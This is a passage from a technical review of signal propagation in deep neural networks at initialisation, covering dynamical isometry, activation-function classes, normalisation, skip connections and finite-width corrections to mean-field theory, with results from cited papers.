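With an activation function, the slopes add their own relative variance in every layer. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, derive a general formula for critical networks. In the notation used here, it is

variance of the squared singular values = L(v_W + v_D).

The weights contribute v_W, which is 1 for Gaussian and 0 for orthogonal matrices. The relative variance of the squared slopes is v_D.

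The slope of ReLU is 0 for half of the neurons and 1 for the other half. Its square has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4, so v_D = 1. The table also includes hard tanh, which leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and sets the rest to −1 or 1, whichever is nearer. For hard tanh, v_D = 1/p − 1, where p is the share of pre-activations between −1 and 1.

| Activation function | Variance, Gaussian weights | Variance, orthogonal weights |
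|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | L | 0 |
| ReLU | 2L | L |
| Hard tanh | L/p | L(1/p − 1) |

For the competition's eight-layer ReLU networks with He initialisation, the formula gives squared singular values with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4. Orthogonal weights would lower the standard deviation only to 2.8. No choice of weight scale or signal size helps, because ReLU has slope zero for half of the neurons at any scale. Each layer therefore blocks half of all directions, and at least half of the singular values of J are zero.

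In a hard-tanh network, smaller signals bring p closer to 1. Pre-activations with a variance of about 0.15 give p = 0.99, and at 100 layers the spectrum then has a variance of about 1 if the weights are orthogonal. Ordinary tanh behaves similarly because its slope is close to 1 near zero. With Gaussian weights, the variance of the spectrum is at least L, however small the signals are. The 2018 paper proves that, for any activation function with slope 1 at zero, only orthogonal weights can keep the spectrum stable as depth grows.

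Shrinking the signals with depth so that the variance stays fixed makes the whole spectrum approach a limiting shape. For a variance of 1/4 and a smooth function such as the error function, which resembles tanh, all singular values in this limit lie between 0.57 and 1.56. Pennington and colleagues found that a ReLU shifted so that its kink lies away from zero also has a stable limit, so the problem with ordinary ReLU is that its kink sits in the middle of the distribution of pre-activations. But a network whose signals stay away from every bend is almost linear, so each layer adds little to the complexity of the function.

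*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* corrects the 2017 calculation for the point on the critical line where the limiting signal size is zero. That calculation assumes that signals have their limiting size in every layer, but at this point they approach it only slowly. For tanh, the mean square of the pre-activations in layer l is about 1/(2l), so the mean squared slope is about 1 − 1/l. The product of these factors falls as 1/L, and so does the mean squared singular value of J. Strict isometry is therefore impossible at this point, even with orthogonal weights.

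Orthogonal weights still treat different directions more evenly. With them, the standard deviation of the squared singular values falls at the same rate as the mean, while with Gaussian weights the ratio of standard deviation to mean grows as √L. Simulations of single networks 256 layers deep and 256 neurons wide, with a sine activation function, confirmed these rates. With Gaussian weights, the theory held only up to a depth comparable to the width.

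In a network of fixed width, the Jacobian's singular values also spread further apart as depth increases. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) studies piecewise-linear networks, such as ReLU networks, with the pattern of active neurons held fixed. It proves that each of the largest singular values grows or shrinks exponentially with depth at its own rate. The largest therefore comes to dominate the rest, and the Jacobian behaves more and more like a low-rank matrix.

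### The effect on training speed

To measure the effect of isometry, Pennington and colleagues trained critical networks with 200 layers of 400 neurons on CIFAR-10. They compared tanh with σw² = 1.05, tanh with σw² = 2, and ReLU with σw² = 2, each with Gaussian weights and again with orthogonal weights. They used four training algorithms, chose the best learning rate for each case and averaged over 30 runs.

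The networks closest to isometry learned fastest. Orthogonal tanh networks with σw² = 1.05 trained several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. The choice between orthogonal and Gaussian weights made a large difference at σw² = 1.05 but little in the other two cases, as the theory predicts. At σw² = 1.05, this choice mattered much more than the choice of training algorithm. The comparison between orthogonal and Gaussian weights is the most informative part of the experiment because the activation function and χ stay the same, whereas the comparison with ReLU changes both the activation function and the spectrum.

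For orthogonal tanh networks trained by plain gradient descent, the number of steps needed to reach about 25% accuracy grew roughly as √L. That threshold is low for a ten-class task, so the result concerns early training. Starting with small but nonzero signals preserved isometry longer during training and gave the fastest learning and the best test accuracy, so perfect isometry was not the best starting point.

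Theory at infinite width cannot fully explain the advantage of orthogonal weights. In that limit, a matrix called the neural tangent kernel determines how the network trains, and it is the same for Gaussian and orthogonal weights. *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks* (Guillen and Gerken, 2026) calculates the leading corrections for finite width n, which are proportional to 1/n. In tanh networks, these corrections level off with depth when the weights are orthogonal, but not when they are Gaussian. This difference may well matter for the CIFAR-10 experiment, where the depth was half the width.

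### Plain networks with 10,000 layers

Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, extended the theory to convolutional networks. These compute each value from a small patch of the previous layer, using the same weights at every position in the image. Each position holds several values, called channels, and the number of channels plays the role of width. The order-to-chaos transition is the same as in an MLP. Independent Gaussian weights again cannot give isometry, so Xiao and colleagues used a construction from wavelet theory to draw random filters that make the whole convolution orthogonal.

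These filters were tested on MNIST in a 4,000-layer tanh network, using the same weight variance for Gaussian and orthogonal initialisations. Accuracy reached 95% after 10,000 training steps with orthogonal weights, but was still below 60% after 90,000 steps with Gaussian weights.

Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 nevertheless fell with depth, even when the networks fitted their training data perfectly. The theory suggests this happens because each random filter mixes neighbouring positions, so differences between parts of an image fade from layer to layer even at criticality. The paper's remedy, Delta-Orthogonal initialisation, sets all initial weights to zero except those at the centre of the filter, which form an orthogonal matrix. Signals then pass through without mixing between positions.

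With this initialisation, Xiao and colleagues trained networks of up to 10,000 layers without skip connections or normalisation. Training took the same number of passes through the data at every depth. The deepest network reached a test accuracy of 99% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, whereas a 2,048-layer network with the earlier orthogonal filters reached only about 70% on CIFAR-10. Good gradients made these very deep networks trainable, but test accuracy stopped improving after some tens or hundreds of layers. A 50-layer network that kept the images at full resolution reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues concluded that skip connections and batch normalisation probably improve the kind of function a network learns, as well as making it easier to train.

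### Does isometry still matter with skip connections?

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. The layer's Jacobian is then the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of the layer's own computation, called the branch. If the branch is small, all singular values of the layer's Jacobian are close to 1. According to *Transforming Rank* (2026), Tarnowski and colleagues showed in 2019 that this gives dynamical isometry for any activation function, including ReLU. The drawback is similar to that of an almost linear tanh network, because small branches make the layers less likely to build on one another's results.

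Isometry remains a useful design goal, but orthogonal initialisation is no longer the only practical way to approach it. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) remarks that several common techniques, including skip connections and some kinds of normalisation, push networks towards isometry, although the evidence ranges from proofs to experiments. *JPmHC Dynamical Isometry via Orthogonal Hyper-Connections* (2026) aims for isometry directly in networks with several parallel skip streams, using orthogonal connections between the streams. *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality* (2025) proposes a weaker condition instead.

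Isometry also does not guarantee a good network. The absolute value function has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so with orthogonal weights J is exactly orthogonal at any depth. But *Transforming Rank* notes that functions of this kind drive different inputs towards the same representation. Two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 2/π, or 0.64, after a single layer, twice as much as with ReLU. The function preserves the distance between nearby inputs but folds space, so distant inputs can land close together. The Jacobian describes only small changes around one input, so it does not reflect this folding.

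### The spectrum of the activations

Random-matrix theory can also describe activations directly. In *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning*, Pennington and Worah (2017) study one random layer, Y = f(WX), where W is a Gaussian weight matrix and the columns of X are m random Gaussian inputs. The matrix YYᵀ/m contains the product of each pair of neurons' activations, averaged over the inputs. If f has mean zero, as a ReLU shifted by a suitable constant does, YYᵀ/m is approximately the covariance matrix of the activations. The theory gives the distribution of its eigenvalues when the numbers of neurons and inputs grow in proportion.

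The activation function enters the result only through two numbers. For pre-activations z with variance 1, they are

η = E[f(z)²] and ζ = (E[f'(z)])².

Here η is the variance of an activation, and ζ is the part of that variance that a linear function of the pre-activation accounts for. The eigenvalues are the same as if each activation were a linear function of the pre-activation plus independent noise of variance η − ζ. For ReLU with its mean subtracted, η is 0.341 and ζ is 0.25, so the linear part accounts for 73% of the variance. For the absolute value with its mean subtracted, ζ is zero, so the eigenvalues are the same as for pure noise.

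This spectrum is nearly the same for every wide layer with Gaussian weights, so one can predict it without looking at the weights. It does not show which neurons vary together, so it cannot replace the pairwise covariances that a fixed-weight prediction needs.

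## How do activation functions, normalisation and skip connections change the predictions?

Activation functions, normalisation and skip connections each change the recursions for signal size, similarity and gradients, but the same method of analysis applies. The method is to calculate how a single layer changes the mean square of a signal and the correlation between two signals, then follow these quantities through many layers.

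### Smooth functions and functions with a kink

At criticality the correlation map has slope 1 at c = 1, so the next term in its expansion determines how fast two signals become alike. For a smooth function such as tanh this term is quadratic:

1 − f(c) ≈ (1 − c) − (1 − c)²/β, with β = 2E[φ'(z)²]/(q* E[φ''(z)²]).

Solving this recursion for large l gives 1 − c ≈ β/l, a rate that Hayou and colleagues prove for a large class of smooth functions. For ReLU, the term after the linear one is a 3/2 power of 1 − c, so 1 − c shrinks faster, as 1/l².

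The difference comes from the kink in ReLU at zero. When two inputs are almost identical, the share of neurons where their pre-activations have opposite signs is proportional to √(1 − c). ReLU removes part of the difference between the two pre-activations at each of these neurons, so a ReLU layer reduces 1 − c by a fraction proportional to √(1 − c). A smooth function has nearly the same slope at both pre-activations, so it reduces 1 − c by a fraction proportional to 1 − c itself. When 1 − c is 0.01, a ReLU layer reduces it by about 3%, while a smooth layer with β = 50 reduces it by 0.02%.

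A tanh network has a line of critical settings, and β grows along it as the bias variance falls. At σb = 0.05, β is about 50, and no layer changes a correlation by more than 1/β, or 0.02, whereas a single ReLU layer raises a correlation of 0 to 0.318. Very small biases also make the signals very small, so Hayou and colleagues recommend choosing σb so that β roughly equals the depth. For tanh networks on MNIST, this rule gives σb = 0.071 at 30 layers and 0.022 at 200 layers. A direct search found the best test accuracy at 0.08 and 0.02, respectively. The match at 200 layers is weaker evidence, because 0.02 was the smallest value in the search.

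Hayou and colleagues also trained critical networks with 200 layers of 300 neurons. After 100 passes through MNIST, test accuracy was 97.2% for tanh, 97.6% for ELU (a smoother relative of ReLU) and 93.6% for ReLU. On CIFAR-10, ReLU reached 37% and the other two at least 44%. When the networks started in the ordered phase, all three functions reached only about 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. The ranking agrees with the theory, but the three functions differ in more than smoothness, for example in their average activation.

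### Three classes of activation function

Physicists group systems into universality classes when they behave alike near a critical point despite different details. For activation functions, the classes describe what happens to the size of a signal. Suppose that there are no biases and that σw² = 1/φ'(0)², so that very small signals keep their size to a first approximation. For a smooth function with φ(0) = 0, the variance map is then

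q⁽ˡ⁾ ≈ q⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a (q⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)²,

and the sign of a determines the class. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, distinguish three:

- Tanh and sine have a negative a. For tanh a is −2, so signals shrink slowly, with a mean square of about 1/(2l).
- ReLU has no such term, because doubling its input doubles its output. With He initialisation, signals of every size keep their size.
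- Swish and GELU, two smooth alternatives to ReLU, have a positive a, so small signals grow. Swish multiplies z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below z. Their values of a are 0.75 and about 1.9.

Under the initialisation above, the signals in a Swish or GELU network cannot settle at a finite size, although Lesser and Chowdhury describe them as doing so. Both functions have slope 1/2 at zero, so σw² is 4. They also resemble ReLU for large inputs, so with this σw² the mean square of a large signal roughly doubles in every layer. A finite limit requires σw² below 2 and nonzero biases. Hayou and colleagues prove that Swish has critical settings of this kind. At these settings, its correlations approach 1 at the rate 1/l, as they do for tanh.

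The sharp boundary between order and chaos also requires enough neurons per layer. In *Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2023) measured how fast small disturbances grow in tanh networks of different widths. With fewer than about ten neurons per layer, disturbances died out at every weight scale tested. In wider networks, they began to grow at a weight scale close to the mean-field prediction.

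### Mixing two functions in one network

Lesser and Chowdhury propose a way to move between the classes. Each neuron draws its activation function at random, Swish with probability p and tanh otherwise, and keeps it from then on. In a wide layer the variance map is then a weighted average of the two separate maps:

q⁽ˡ⁾ = σw² (p E[Swish(z)²] + (1 − p) E[tanh(z)²]), with z of variance q⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾.

If every neuron instead applied a weighted sum of both functions, the map would also contain the average of their product, and the critical p would have no simple formula.

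Swish enlarges small signals and tanh shrinks them. If a fraction p of the neurons use Swish and the rest use tanh, the two effects cancel to leading order when 3p/16 = 2(1 − p), so p = 32/35 ≈ 0.91. ReLU has no quadratic term, so it can't replace either function in this balance. In a mixture of ReLU and tanh, even a small share of tanh neurons makes the signals shrink as 1/l.

In simulations with 20 layers of 500 neurons and inputs of variance 1, the mean square of the signal stayed constant with depth when p was about 0.83. It fell with depth at lower p and rose at higher p. Small disturbances also changed from shrinking to growing at p ≈ 0.83. With an input variance of 0.05, this point moved to 0.89, closer to the small-signal prediction.

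The dependence on input size means the mixture only partly reproduces ReLU's behaviour. At p = 0.83, the variance map still shrinks small signals, but it enlarges the mean square of very large ones by about 10% per layer, because tanh levels off and Swish does not. ReLU preserves signals of every size, while the mixture preserves only those of one intermediate size, and any deviation from that size grows with depth. The mixture is smooth, however, which is an advantage for methods that use second derivatives.

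Lesser and Chowdhury also trained networks with different values of p on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Test accuracy was highest at an intermediate p, which was closer to 0.83 for MNIST than for Fashion-MNIST. But these networks had only two hidden layers, and the theory predicts that tuning p matters little in shallow networks, so the advantage of mixing may have another cause.

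### Designing the correlation map

In *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021) adjust the activation function to control the correlation map of the whole network. In a deep network this map often becomes degenerate, sending almost all input correlations to nearly the same output correlation. The network then trains slowly or generalises poorly.

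Their method, deep kernel shaping, relies on a mathematical property of correlation maps. If all signals have the same size, the map is a power series

f(c) = a₀ + a₁c + a₂c² + …

whose coefficients are never negative and add up to 1. Its value at c = 0 is a₀, and its slope at c = 1 is a₁ + 2a₂ + 3a₃ + …. If a₀ is zero, the slope exceeds 1 by exactly a₂ + 2a₃ + …. A slope only slightly above 1 therefore forces all the higher coefficients to be small, so the map stays close to f(c) = c over its whole range. Two numbers are enough to rule out degeneracy.

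ReLU fails the condition on a₀ because its positive average makes a₀ equal to 1/π in every layer. Deep kernel shaping uses four constants to rescale and shift the activation function's input and output. A suitable shift makes the average activation zero, and therefore a₀ too. But if a₀ is zero and the slope is exactly 1, the function must be linear. The method therefore sets the slope slightly above 1 in each layer, by an amount that depends on the network's depth and structure. In a plain network the slopes multiply, so 100 layers with a slope of 1.004 each have a total slope of about 1.5. Another condition keeps the network from being so close to linear that its weights must move very far before it can learn anything nonlinear.

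These adjustments do not change which functions the network can represent, because different weights and biases could have the same effect. Martens and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With the adjustments, residual networks (which have skip connections) without normalisation layers trained about as fast as standard ones. Networks without skip connections also reached that speed when trained with a stronger algorithm than plain gradient descent, such as Shampoo or K-FAC, which uses approximate information about curvature. K-FAC did not reach that speed without the adjustments. Test accuracy was slightly lower than for standard networks, so controlling the initial correlation map helped training speed more than generalisation.

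### Batch normalisation

For each neuron, batch normalisation subtracts the mean pre-activation over a batch of B inputs and divides by the standard deviation. The activation function then acts on the result. Subtracting the mean cancels the biases, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the weights, so σw and σb no longer control whether the network is ordered or chaotic.

The output for one input now depends on all the others, so the theory has to follow the B × B matrix Σ of covariances between the batch's signals. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* derives the recursion

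Σ⁽ˡ⁾ = E[φ(ẑ) φ(ẑ)ᵀ],

where ẑ contains one neuron's normalised pre-activations for the B inputs, and the pre-activations before normalisation are Gaussian with covariance Σ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾. For common activation functions, the batch approaches a state in which all signals have the same size and all pairs have the same correlation. For ReLU and a large batch this correlation is 1/π, because subtracting the average makes the inputs nearly uncorrelated and ReLU then raises a correlation of 0 to 1/π. The remaining differences between pairs shrink by a factor of about 0.73 per layer, so information about which inputs were originally alike disappears exponentially.

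The effect on gradients is easiest to calculate for a large batch. If z is a standard Gaussian, ReLU(z) has a mean square of 0.5 and a variance of 0.341. The next normalisation removes the average and enlarges the remaining variance to 1. A gradient passing back through the layer undergoes the same enlargement and is multiplied by the slopes of ReLU, whose mean square is 0.5. Each layer therefore multiplies the mean square of the gradient by

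E[φ'(z)²]/Var[φ(z)] = 0.5/0.341 ≈ 1.47.

Over 50 layers this amounts to a factor of about 200 million. No other nonlinear activation function avoids the problem, because the variance of φ(z) equals its mean squared slope when φ is linear and is smaller otherwise. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* proves the corresponding result for finite batches, provided the batch reaches the symmetric state described above. This contradicts a conjecture in the original batch normalisation paper that the technique would bring the singular values of each layer's Jacobian close to 1.

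The growth of gradients reflects chaos in the forward pass. In one demonstration, two batches of 64 inputs, identical except for one input, were passed through a network with no activation function. The batches still became less alike with depth, because changing one input changes the normalisation of all the others.

In experiments with ReLU networks of width 384, networks with more than about 50 layers failed to train on MNIST at every batch size. Results on CIFAR-10 were nearly the same. This limit was about 16 times the depth over which the squared gradient grows by a factor of e. Like the earlier factor of six, the 16 is an empirical fit.

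Batch-normalised networks of 10 to 50 layers could be trained even though their gradients exploded. The first training step greatly enlarges the weights of the early layers, where the gradients are largest. Under batch normalisation, larger weights receive smaller gradients, so the gradients even out after this step. In deeper networks, the first step enlarges the early layers' weights so much that they hardly change afterwards. Making the activation function closer to linear allowed deeper networks to be trained, as did adding a much larger constant than usual to the variance in batch normalisation. With a constant near 1, the gradients no longer exploded. *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (2023) also looks for batch-normalised networks without gradient explosion.

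Some networks with batch normalisation can be trained beyond the limit of 50 layers. Hayou and colleagues added batch normalisation to their 200-layer networks, and the ReLU version reached 93.1% accuracy on MNIST, almost the same as without it. ELU fell from 97.6% to 93.4%, and tanh fell to chance. They tuned the learning rate and trained for 100 passes through the data, ten times as many as in the other MNIST experiment, which may explain why the results differ. Both experiments nevertheless show that normalisation alone does not make a plain deep network easier to train.

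Batch normalisation makes the neurons' average activations more alike. In a plain ReLU network, some neurons have large averages and others have averages near zero. Batch normalisation gives every pre-activation mean 0 and variance 1 over the batch, so in a wide network with large batches every neuron's average activation is close to 0.399. A single ensemble average then predicts the individual neurons well, at least while the weights are random.

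### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation computes the average and standard deviation over a layer's neurons separately for each input, so one input cannot affect another. The ordinary variance and correlation maps are therefore enough to analyse it.

In a wide random layer, the pre-activations for one input already average about zero over the neurons. Normalising them therefore does little more than set q to 1. Without biases, the gradient factor becomes

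χ = E[φ'(z)²]/E[φ(z)²], with z standard Gaussian.

The denominator is the mean square, whereas batch normalisation uses the variance. For ReLU, χ = 0.5/0.5 = 1, so gradients keep their size regardless of the weight variance. The correlation map is the same as without normalisation, so the correlation between two inputs still approaches 1, with the gap shrinking as 1/l² at depth l. For tanh, χ is about 1.18, so the network is chaotic unless biases compensate.

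Normalisation placed after ReLU, rather than before it, subtracts the layer's positive average activation, and the gradient factor is 1.47, as with batch normalisation. The position also matters in transformers, where layer normalisation is common and skip connections surround it.

### Skip connections

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, analyse skip connections in layers of the form

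x⁽ˡ⁾ = x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + V⁽ˡ⁾ φ(W⁽ˡ⁾x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾),

where V and W are random matrices with entries of variance σv²/n and σw²/n. (Their full version also has biases.) The branch, which is the second term, has random weights of its own, so its output is uncorrelated with its input, and the mean squares add:

mean square of x⁽ˡ⁾ = mean square of x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + σv² E[φ(z)²].

The mean square of the gradient grows by a factor of 1 + σv²σw² E[φ'(z)²] with each step back. This factor is at least 1, so gradients do not vanish.

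With tanh, each branch adds at most a constant, so the mean square of the signal grows in proportion to the depth l. Larger signals push more neurons into the flat parts of tanh, so the mean squared slope falls as 1/√l. Multiplying the gradient factors over L layers then shows that the mean square of the gradient grows as about exp(A√L) for some constant A. This is much slower than exponential growth but faster than any power of the depth. For σw = σv = 1 and no biases, A is about 1.06, which gives roughly 40,000-fold growth over 100 layers. The distance of correlations from their limit does follow a power of depth, shrinking at a rate between l^(−0.36) and l^(−0.5), depending on the biases.

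With ReLU, each layer multiplies the mean square of the signal by 1 + s/2, where s = σv²σw². The signal therefore grows exponentially, and in one of Yang and Schoenholz's simulations the numbers overflowed after about 100 layers. The gradient with respect to the signals grows by the same factor going backward. The weight gradients are still equally large in every layer, because each is the product of a signal and a gradient, and the signal's growth going forward cancels the gradient's growth going backward.

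The similarity of inputs in a residual ReLU network still approaches 1 at the rate 1/l². The new correlation is a weighted average of the old one and the one that a plain ReLU layer would produce:

c⁽ˡ⁾ = (c⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + (s/2) f(c⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾))/(1 + s/2).

With s = 2, each layer produces half as much change as a plain layer. Skip connections thus make tanh correlations away from criticality change polynomially with depth rather than exponentially, but for ReLU at criticality they only reduce the constant.

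Yang and Schoenholz trained residual networks of many depths and weight variances on MNIST. For tanh, gradient growth predicted which initialisations worked, and the largest weight variance that still gave the best accuracy was inversely proportional to depth. For ReLU, the best networks were those that moved signals furthest apart without numerical overflow, even though their gradients exploded more. The right weight variance for a residual network therefore depends on its depth, which He initialisation ignores. These experiments used fully connected networks without normalisation, so the results do not directly apply to the residual networks used in practice.

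### Scaling the branches with depth

A common way to make the initialisation depend on depth is to multiply every branch by 1/√L. The variance of each branch then falls by a factor of L, and the growth of a ReLU signal over the whole network is

(1 + s/(2L))ᴸ ≈ e^(s/2).

With s = 2, the mean square and the gradient each grow by a total factor of about 2.7 at any large depth. Without the scaling, the mean square would double in every layer. Two unrelated inputs end with a correlation of about 0.25 however deep the network is, compared with more than 0.98 after 100 unscaled layers. The scaling also bounds signal size and gradients for tanh.

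Normalisation inside the branches has a similar but weaker effect. If each branch applies batch normalisation, ReLU and a weight matrix in that order, every branch adds the same amount of variance, so after l layers the normalisation divides by a number proportional to √l. The gradient factor falls from 1.47 in the plain network to about 1 + 1.47/l. Over L layers, the mean square of the gradient therefore grows roughly as L^1.47, compared with 1.47ᴸ in the plain network. At 50 layers, this is a factor of a few hundred instead of 200 million.

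The table gives the predictions for very wide networks at initialisation. The last column describes the mean square of the gradient with respect to the signals, from the output back to the input.

| Design choice | Signal size | Similarity between inputs | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, critical, with biases | Settles at a fixed value | 1 − c falls as 1/l | Stable |
| ReLU, He initialisation | Constant | 1 − c falls as 1/l² | Stable |
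| Swish, critical, with biases | Settles at a fixed value | 1 − c falls as 1/l | Stable |
| Tanh/Swish mixture at critical p | Constant for one signal size only | Close inputs separate or merge slowly | Nearly stable |
| Deep kernel shaping | Constant | Whole-network map stays close to c | Modest total growth |
| Batch normalisation with ReLU | Reset in every layer | All pairs approach 0.318 exponentially | Grow by 1.47 per layer |
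| Layer normalisation before ReLU | Reset in every layer | 1 − c falls as 1/l² | Stable |
| Skip connections with tanh | Mean square grows as l | Approaches its limit as a power of l | Grow as exp(A√L) |
| Skip connections with ReLU | Grows exponentially | 1 − c falls as 1/l² | Grow exponentially, but weight gradients are equal across layers |
| Skip connections with ReLU, branches scaled by 1/√L | Bounded growth | Limited change at any depth | Bounded growth |

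## What can the infinite-width average not say about one actual network?

Mean-field theory describes an average over infinitely wide random networks. An actual network has a finite width, so its signals can be much larger or smaller than the theory predicts. It also has one particular set of weights, which gives each neuron its own average activation. An expansion in the ratio of depth to width, L/n, corrects the theory for finite width, but the result is still an average over weights.

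### How fluctuations build up with depth

Take a ReLU network with He initialisation and one fixed input, and let S⁽ˡ⁾ be the mean square of the activations in layer l. Given the activations of layer l − 1, the n pre-activations in layer l are independent Gaussians with variance 2S⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, so

S⁽ˡ⁾ = S⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ × (2/n) Σᵢ ReLU(Zᵢ)², with Zᵢ independent standard Gaussians.

ReLU(Z)² has mean 1/2 and variance 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4, so each layer multiplies S by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. Each layer has fresh weights, which makes the factors independent. After L layers,

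E[S²]/E[S]² = (1 + 5/n)ᴸ ≈ e^(5L/n).

S² is proportional to the fourth power of the signal's norm. The ratio of the mean of S² to the squared mean of S is 1 at infinite width, 1.86 at width 256 and depth 32, and 1.08 at width 1,024 and depth 16. At width n, each layer adds a relative variance of about 5/n in a ReLU network and 2/n in a linear one. The ReLU figure is higher because the number of active neurons also varies.

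Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, prove the stronger result that the logarithm of S is approximately Gaussian, with variance β = 5L/n and mean −β/2, because it is a sum of many small random terms. Their theorem is about the length of the Jacobian times a fixed vector, but it also covers the signal itself, because the output of a ReLU network without biases equals the Jacobian times the input. Non-Gaussian weights with a symmetric distribution give the same law, apart from a small correction in the first layer.

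The following figures come from these formulas, for an input that gives S an ensemble average of 1.

| Width n | Depth L | L/n | E[S²] | Median of S | Range of S in the middle 68% of networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 16 | 0.016 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0.73 to 1.27 |
| 256 | 8 | 0.031 | 1.17 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 1.37 |
| 256 | 32 | 0.125 | 1.86 | 0.73 | 0.33 to 1.61 |
| 64 | 96 | 1.5 | about 1,400 | 0.02 | 0.002 to 0.36 |

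The average of S is 1 in every row, but in the last row almost no network has a signal of that size. A few networks with enormous signals raise the average to 1.

Because of these fluctuations, the order of the two limits matters. The logarithm of S goes to zero if the width goes to infinity at a fixed depth, but drifts without bound if the depth goes to infinity at a fixed width. Letting both grow with L/n fixed gives the log-normal law above, which neither separate limit shows.

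Different inputs to the same network share only part of this variation. For the competition's networks of width 256 and depth 8, S has a relative standard deviation of 41% for a single input. By a rough calculation, averaging S over all inputs to the same network reduces this to 27%. The spread in the Hugging Face data is comparable, with the variance over inputs ranging from 0.12 to 0.20 around a predicted 0.166.

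### Corrections in powers of L/n

For a fixed input and random weights, a pre-activation is a Gaussian whose variance differs from network to network. This mixture has heavier tails than a single Gaussian, and its fourth cumulant is positive rather than zero. Hanin (2022) derives a recursion for this cumulant in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*. To leading order, each layer of width n multiplies the existing cumulant by a factor and adds a term proportional to 1/n. The factor is 1 for ReLU with He initialisation, so the terms accumulate in proportion to L/n over L layers. After 32 layers of width 256, the fourth cumulant is about 2.6 times the squared variance.

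Hanin proves that, at a fixed depth, the kth cumulant is of order n^(1 − k/2) for even k, so higher cumulants are smaller when the width n is large. But corrections of order 1/nᵐ often grow with the depth L as Lᵐ, so a wide network is close to the infinite-width theory only if it is also much wider than it is deep. Hanin therefore calls L/n the effective depth of a network. For tanh and related activation functions, he proves that the leading terms of the fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants depend on depth and width only through L/n. For the same functions, the variance of the gradients also grows as L/n. He conjectures that the pattern for cumulants holds more generally.

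Roberts, Yaida and Hanin build a theory of trained networks on this expansion in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021). They argue that the order-1/n correction accurately describes a trained network's output when L/n is small but not zero. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) explains that the neurons no longer interact in the limit L/n = 0. Such a network cannot learn new features from its data. The expansion breaks down when L/n is large, although skip connections extend the range of depths it can describe.

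### The edge of chaos in a typical network

Random factors with an average of 1 still shrink a signal in most networks. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, gives an example. If each layer multiplies a quantity by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, its average over networks stays constant, but a typical network has as many factors of 0.9 as of 1.1, so the quantity shrinks by 1% every two layers.

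Caesar applies this reasoning to the squared distance between two nearly identical inputs. In a typical network its logarithm changes on average by

log χ + a/n

per layer, where a is a negative constant that depends on the activation function and the size of the signal. A typical network is therefore critical when χ is slightly above 1, which requires larger weights than mean-field theory recommends. For tanh with σb² = 0.05, the critical σw² rises by about 7.9/n. At width 64 this formula gives 0.12, and simulations gave 0.14. With orthogonal weights the shift was about a quarter as large, because only the activation function then adds noise.

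Earlier calculations found no shift in the critical point at order 1/n, but simulations found one. Caesar points out that the calculations average over networks, while the simulations follow single networks. A few networks in which distances grow dominate the ensemble average, so the average distance stays constant at a weight variance slightly below the mean-field value. The calculations also hold the depth fixed, so a shift of order 1/n appears only as a correction of relative size L/n. It becomes recognisable as a new critical point when the depth L is comparable to the width n.

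Gradients follow the same statistics. In tanh networks of width 64, the median squared gradient fell to 8% of its original value over 96 layers at the mean-field critical point, compared with 83% at the corrected critical point.

The correction made little difference to training. Caesar trained 100 tanh networks of width 64 and depth 96 on MNIST for each initialisation. Average test accuracy was 89.3% at the mean-field critical point and 90.3% at the corrected one, which is within statistical error. For ReLU networks of the same shape, a slightly larger weight variance keeps the median signal size constant, but accuracy stayed below 50% with or without this increase. Larger weights only rescale the signals in a ReLU network, so they do not reduce the spread between networks.

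The ratio of width to depth also limits how much information a signal retains about its input. Caesar sent 128 pairs of inputs through each tanh network and estimated how much information about their original similarity remained at the end. At criticality and with small signals, the estimate was close to ½ log₂(1 + 1.2n/L) bits per pair for width n and depth L. The formula gives 1.7 bits at width 256 and depth 32, and 3.1 bits at width 1,024 and depth 16. Estimates for ReLU networks were lower by a factor of 1.3 to 4.6. The estimate treats the scatter between pairs as Gaussian noise, so it is only an approximate measure of information.

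### From correlations to neuron averages

The correlation map gives the squared mean activation, averaged over the neurons in a layer. Applying the same reasoning to pre-activations gives the whole distribution of neuron averages. The derivation is informal and does not come from a published source.

Feed many independent random inputs to an infinitely wide ReLU network with He initialisation. Any two of them are almost unrelated, so every pair has the same correlation c by the time it reaches a given layer. Over the draw of the weights, one neuron's pre-activations for these inputs are jointly Gaussian, with variance 2 and covariance 2c. Values with these properties have the form

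z_a = √(2c) M + √(2(1 − c)) ε_a,

where M and all the ε_a are independent standard Gaussians. M is the same for every input a, so it depends only on the weights, while ε_a changes with the input. Once the weights are fixed, the neuron's pre-activation therefore has mean √(2c) M and varies around it with variance 2(1 − c). The correlation c is the share of the mean square that comes from the neuron's own fixed mean.

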